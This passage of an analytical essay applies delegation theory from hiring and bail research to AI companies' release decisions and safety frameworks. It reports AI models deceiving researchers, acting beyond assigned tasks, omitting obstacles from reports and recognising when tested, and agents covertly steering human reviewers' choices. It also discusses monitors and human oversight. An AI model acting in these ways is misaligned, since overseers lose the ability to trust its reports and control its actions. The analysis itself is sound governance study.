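They counted one override for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose five applicants rated green and five with the lower rating of yellow apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager hired the yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two overrides. Hiring four yellows ahead of all five greens would have made 20, so the manager's override rate is 10%.

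The average override rate was 22%, and it varied widely among the 445 managers. A manager whose rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers overrode the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so most should have made the best hires. Both figures compare managers at the same location, and the 6% figure also adjusts for differences in their applicant pools.

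The managers might still have been right if their green applicants happened to be weak. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that managers were giving up tenure to get more productive workers.

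The study has no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result also held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this error is less likely. The result suggests that many managers overrode the test too often, but not that the firms should have banned overrides. Private judgement may also be more useful in complex jobs than in the ones studied.

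### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, often after seeing a risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

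A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be worse at judging risk or just more lenient. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it lacked. The weaker judges tended to overreact to striking events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

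A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides contrary evidence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had. Showing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them worse.

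The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain part of the conflict. The Wisconsin recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations were especially likely to call for bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed to remove this kind of difference. A board that compares a developer with a test score should also hold the release rate fixed, or it may mistake a badly chosen cutoff for a bad test. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research and find mixed results on whether algorithms predict better than judges, and little evidence on when overrides help.

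### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. It arises wherever someone screens cases in or out.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, so the outcomes under judges who released nearly everyone indicated what would have happened to people whom other judges detained. By extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, they estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Without the random assignment, the same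 data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

A board can't compare its decisions with those of lenient boards given a random share of the same models, because no such boards exist. If a safety team blocks a model, the board may never learn whether the model was safe, so the record will reveal an eager developer's mistakes much more readily than a cautious team's.

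Records of released models can mislead too. Suppose the developer whose private check is right 90% of the time releases only models that pass it. Among models that the public evidence rates as 80% likely to be safe, about 3% of those released turn out to be unsafe. A board that looked only at releases might conclude that this rating was far too pessimistic and that the board could release every model with it. If it did, 20% of those models would be unsafe. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this kind of private information makes the problem of missing outcomes worse.

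An agent may override a test because it knows more, because the case is unusual, or because somebody has put pressure on it. A high failure rate among overrides may mean only that those cases were harder. Agents may also have aims that the board isn't measuring. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations systematically, in ways that suggested other objectives. A board that counts only safety incidents will ignore the benefits lost when a release is blocked.

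A recommendation can change what an agent is willing to do. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, apparently because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. A developer might likewise be more willing to release a doubtful model if the result of an official test supports release, so agreement with the test is weak evidence that the developer's own information was favourable.

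Randomisation deals with some of these problems. The Wisconsin trial left every decision with the judge and randomised only whether the judge saw the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this design is enough to measure the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the recommendation, even though many individual outcomes remain unknown. A developer could run a similar trial on requests for access to a restricted model.

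### How many decisions a check needs

Tens of thousands of bail cases were too few to evaluate each judge reliably. The average judge in the city had about 610 cases and released about 500 of the defendants. With a misconduct rate of around 16%, one judge's rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from chance alone, larger than the 2.4-point average difference between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm, and warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on.

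Suppose a board wants to know whether a developer is releasing AI models using the board's cutoff of 95% or the developer's preferred 85%. If the evidence is evenly spread above the cutoff, about 2.5% of releases will be unsafe with the board's cutoff and 7.5% with the developer's. The table shows how many releases the board would need to observe. The first two rows use 95% confidence. The last two allow a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a developer that uses the board's cutoff and a 20% chance of missing one that doesn't.

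| What the board wants to establish | Releases needed | Years, at ten releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of releases are unsafe, given that none has failed | 59 | 6 |
| Fewer than 1% of releases are unsafe, given that none has failed | 299 | 30 |
| The developer's cutoff is 85%, not 95% | About 100 | 10 |
| The developer's cutoff is 90%, not 95% | Over 300 | Over 30 |

Ten frontier releases a year is a high estimate for one developer. Even after ten releases without a failure, the true share of unsafe releases could still be as high as 26%. The table also assumes that the board learns of every unsafe release. If it learns of only half, it needs about twice as many releases to tell the two cutoffs apart. Over ten years, the developer's staff, methods and models would all change, so the early releases would be weak evidence of its current judgement.

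Rare disasters are harder still. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a developer has a 61% chance of making 50 releases without one. Such a record hardly distinguishes this developer from one that is ten times safer, though the difference might matter more to the board than everything else in the record.

The board can learn more from each model by hiding some test results from the developer. Frankel shows that hidden results can eliminate the effect of bias when there are many cases and the principal (here, the board) knows how accurate the agent's (the developer's) signals are. The agent reports its private signal for every case, and the principal checks how much the reports vary and how closely they track the hidden results. In the numerical example, honest reports have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the test. If the agent distorts its reports but keeps their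 variance at 2, the covariance falls, and the principal selects cases at random. The agent dislikes random selection enough that it reports honestly to avoid it.

A board could adapt this by asking a developer to predict how a model will do on several hundred tasks that only outside testers have run. One release would then provide hundreds of observations about how accurately the developer reports what it knows. The check would cover only testable abilities, and it would fail if the developer learned the results before making its predictions.

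## Applying the analysis to AI companies' release decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already published rules for releasing models, but an outsider could not have used them to predict either decision.

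### OpenAI's cutoff and who can move it

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of staff makes a recommendation, leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Leadership is therefore both the advisory group's principal and the board's agent. Governments are a further principal, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law.

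The governance framework sorts models into three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the top cyber tier, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI may release a model if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The framework describes the harms an unsafe release could cause, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but it doesn't say how probable they must be for the risk to be unacceptable, so it has nothing that corresponds to the board's 95% in the earlier examples.

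OpenAI decides in advance which test results suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. Some tests can rule a tier out, but none can prove that a model has reached it, so the company makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". It has sometimes been cautious when evidence was missing, treating a model as having reached a tier because it could not rule that out, but OpenAI also decides when the evidence is missing.

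The company can also change the rules. Its advisory group, several department heads or its executives may propose an update, and its legal staff oversee the process. Two boards or board committees see any material change, though the framework doesn't require either to approve it, and the public sees it within 30 days after it takes effect. An agent that can lower its own floor this way is constrained only by the damage the change would do to its reputation.

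In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the same framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as working in the opposite order, with an organisation setting its criteria for acceptable risk before it judges the risk against them.

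Rewriting the rules at such a moment doesn't necessarily loosen them. OpenAI was also adding monitoring that used about 20% more computing power, and according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. A board could still ask that, until a model's release is decided, the developer only tighten the rules for that model, not loosen them.

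### What the two Astra decisions reveal

OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without help.

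The governance framework sets no pass mark for this kind of behaviour. Its tiers for loss of control measure what a model can do, and OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory. So the "bar" was the company's own, and OpenAI seems to have been stricter than its published rules required. An agent behaves this way when a floor doesn't bind, like the countries that charge tariffs well below their agreed ceilings.

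One such decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's usual cutoff. Suppose the evidence of safety for models that come up for release is evenly spread between 80% and 100%. A developer with a cutoff of 95% would shelve three in four models, and one with a cutoff of 85% would shelve one in four. Seeing a model shelved therefore triples the odds that the cutoff is 95% rather than 85%, and seeing the next one released divides those odds by three. On these assumptions, the two Astra decisions cancel out.

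OpenAI's announcement of the November model, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Somebody had to decide that the improvement outweighed the omissions, or that instructions added to OpenAI's coding tool had reduced the omissions enough. That decision can't be made with a single cutoff, because the results aren't measured on a single scale.

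The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens the evidence from every test it passed. The check in the earlier examples is right 90% of the time, so a pass raises confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 97%. If an unsafe model recognises the check half the time and always passes when it does, its chance of passing rises from 10% to 55%, and a pass raises confidence only to 87%. A board that needs 95% confidence should then no longer release the model on that result, even though the reported score is unchanged.

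Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a developer submitted five unsafe models in turn to the original check, the chance that at least one passed would be 41%. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been a real improvement on the model OpenAI shelved, but a board should ask what changed between attempts as well as whether the last one passed.

### When "no-go" still means internal use

Most of the examples so far gave the board a payoff of zero if it didn't release the model. In practice, a developer that doesn't release a model can still let its own staff and software use it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of incidents in 2026 in which companies temporarily lost control of AI agents. All of the incidents began with models in use inside the companies.

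Suppose the board gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 19 from releasing an unsafe one, as before. Internal use gains it 0.3 if the model is safe and loses it 4 if it isn't. The board should then release the model if it is more than 95.5% sure of its safety, use it internally between 93.0% and 95.5%, and not use it at all below 93.0%. A board that wrongly thought internal use was harmless would use the model internally however dangerous it seemed.

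OpenAI's governance framework covers models that the company has released, and internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would move the first decision earlier still, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, an aspiration. If the harm starts with internal use, a board that controls only the public launch does not control the decision that leads to the harm.

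### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

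Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an estimate based on internal data. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably with help from AI systems inside the company. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree that the threshold applied and still disagree about whether anyone had observed the speed-up.

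A more exact threshold would remove only part of this discretion, because whoever chooses the measure would keep much of it. If the policy had set the threshold at a doubling, METR's estimate would be almost exactly at the threshold, and whether it counted as crossed would depend on the choice of tasks and of the earlier period. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on research that nobody can specify well.

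The "observed or expected" wording is still a good design for an agent that leans towards going ahead. It sets a minimum level of caution, because a measured speed-up triggers the threshold even if the developer would rather wait, and it lets the developer act earlier on private information that no outsider can check. But it works only if someone other than the developer judges the measurements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work dropped out of the assessment midway. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In November the company used its discretion cautiously, but under the same rule it could have waited.

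### Limits measured by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could agree on and that would leave less to judgment. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Its logarithm is called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Under his proposal, developers would commit not to pass a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring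 AI behaviour.

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check it or a penalty for crossing it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman has said that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

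A limit that moves with evidence can be better than a fixed one, as with the sliding deadline for experiments, so the objection is too harsh on the form of the proposal. The objection is much stronger about who judges the evidence, because a developer that decides when its own monitoring is good enough can raise its own limit.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, a company can change its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests, and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

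The second drawback is gaming in the ordinary sense, where the developer inflates the scores. In the floor example, with a bias of 0.2, a floor of 0.2 reduced the board's expected loss from 0.0173 to 0.0147. If the developer can make every score look 0.2 better than it is, that floor has no effect. A board that knows this can fully offset the inflation by raising the floor to 0.4. If the board thinks the scores are equally likely to be honest or inflated by 0.2, its best floor is about 0.27, which gives an expected loss of 0.0156. Uncertainty about gaming therefore removes about a third of the floor's benefit, provided that there is some limit to how much the developer can inflate the scores.

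For perplexity, even an honest choice about how to split text can have this effect. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more of them than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. Splitting the passage into 400 tokens gives one company a loss per token of 0.75, while splitting it into 500 gives the other 0.60, which would already be past a limit of 0.70. A company could move away from the limit by using longer tokens. Measuring loss per character would fix that, but each company also tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan considers only the trends comparable.

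The other two drawbacks are more serious because they put models in the wrong order. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as oaoage reports them. The capability index is Anthropic's own, and the limit of 0.89 is hypothetical.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Within a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
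| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

This limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed two models that were more capable. Changing the level doesn't help, because any limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5. Raising the floor lets a board correct for inflated scores, but not for a measure that ranks the models wrongly.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a gain that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under the limit (range 16 to 34). Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a limit gave companies more reason to work on everything except pretraining. Pachocki has called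 for a "stopping point", but on these figures a limit on perplexity alone would slow progress, not stop it.

Kaplan would instead combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies differ less than this suggests, because Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Several measures are harder to game than one, but a developer that may weigh them against each other regains the discretion that the limit removed. Requiring a pause when any one measure crosses its limit would be safer, though it would cause some unnecessary pauses.

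### Decisions reserved for people

So far the agent has been a company or a team of people. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, consider companies handing decisions to their own AI agents. Senior staff such as chief executives and safety committees still make the important go/no-go decisions. They propose that companies publish a list of decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as approving large training runs, deploying a model internally or externally, and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

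Delegation theory gives a strong reason for such a list. In the earlier example with an ally or an opponent, the board should hand over a release decision only if it is at least 69% sure that the agent is an ally. Companies have trouble becoming that confident about an AI agent through testing. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

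Even when a human signs off on a decision, an AI agent may have determined it. In 86% of cases in a trial the paper cites, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Suppose human reviewers catch only 14% of an opponent's bad proposals and never block a good one. This is a pessimistic reading of the trial, since some people would have chosen those options anyway. Under this assumption, the board needs to be 66% sure that the agent is an ally, hardly less than with no review. If the reviewers catch 90%, the board needs to be only 18% sure. A list of decisions reserved for humans is therefore worth much less than evidence that those humans can tell a bad proposal from a good one.

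Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security tests screeners the same way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray feeds. Release records contain little data, but a company can plant as many test cases in a few weeks as it would get from years of releases. The results would probably overstate how well the reviewers normally perform, because they may be more careful when they suspect a test.

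The paper's examples of reserved decisions also include shutting down AI agents and training runs, but the theoretical argument is weaker for these. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An automatic monitor with the power to stop the run could have acted much sooner. If people can restart a run, a mistaken stop only delays it, so a company could let AI monitors stop runs but leave every decision to go ahead to people. The company would have to watch for monitors that repeatedly stop safety research, since a misaligned agent could also misuse the power to stop work.

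Human review has little spare capacity. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take about two years to review.

### Which assumptions survive

Three of the four assumptions that support a well-chosen floor are doubtful in these cases, and the fourth, that the board knows the developer's bias, matters less than it seems. A developer's eagerness to release surely changes with its competitive position. Suppose its bias is 0.1 when it has a comfortable lead and 0.4 when a rival is about to launch, and the two situations are equally likely. A board that could tell them apart would set floors of 0.1 and 0.4, but one that couldn't would set a single floor of about 0.29 and still get three quarters of the benefit.

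Commitment is a harder problem. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's updated framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the example, the floor should be higher when a rival is about to launch, because that is when the developer is most biased. A board that reversed the two floors, setting 0.4 when the developer has a comfortable lead and 0.1 when a rival is about to launch, would do slightly worse than with no floor.

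One argument for the clause is that if a rival's model already lets attackers do something, a second model that does the same adds less harm, so the board's own standard should fall too. This justifies a lower floor only for the dangers that the rival's model has already created, and a developer under pressure is a poor judge of which those are. A board could allow the adjustment but require someone outside the company to confirm that the two models' dangers overlap.

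The single dimension fails most clearly for perplexity, but it also fails for the Astra models, whose results improved on some tests and worsened on others. A board can keep a separate floor for each danger it cares about, so that a good result in one area can't make up for a bad one in another. These floors also block some releases that would have been worthwhile overall.

Whether a limit on release decisions can be enforced depends on who the principal is. OpenAI's leadership can stop a launch, as it did in September. A government that relies on voluntary promises can't. Rival companies can't stop each other either, so a company that expects others to ignore the limit has a reason to ignore it too. OpenAI has said that it will build industry standards "with or without government support", and Altman and Brockman report that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models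 hurt it competitively.

In the floor example, a floor still helped if it held for more than one model in nine. But that result assumed that whether the developer could bypass the floor was unrelated to how dangerous the model was. A company is probably most tempted to break a voluntary limit for a model that puts it ahead of everyone else, and that model may also be the most dangerous. If the floor holds only for models that pose little danger, a high rate of compliance doesn't show that it reduces risk much.
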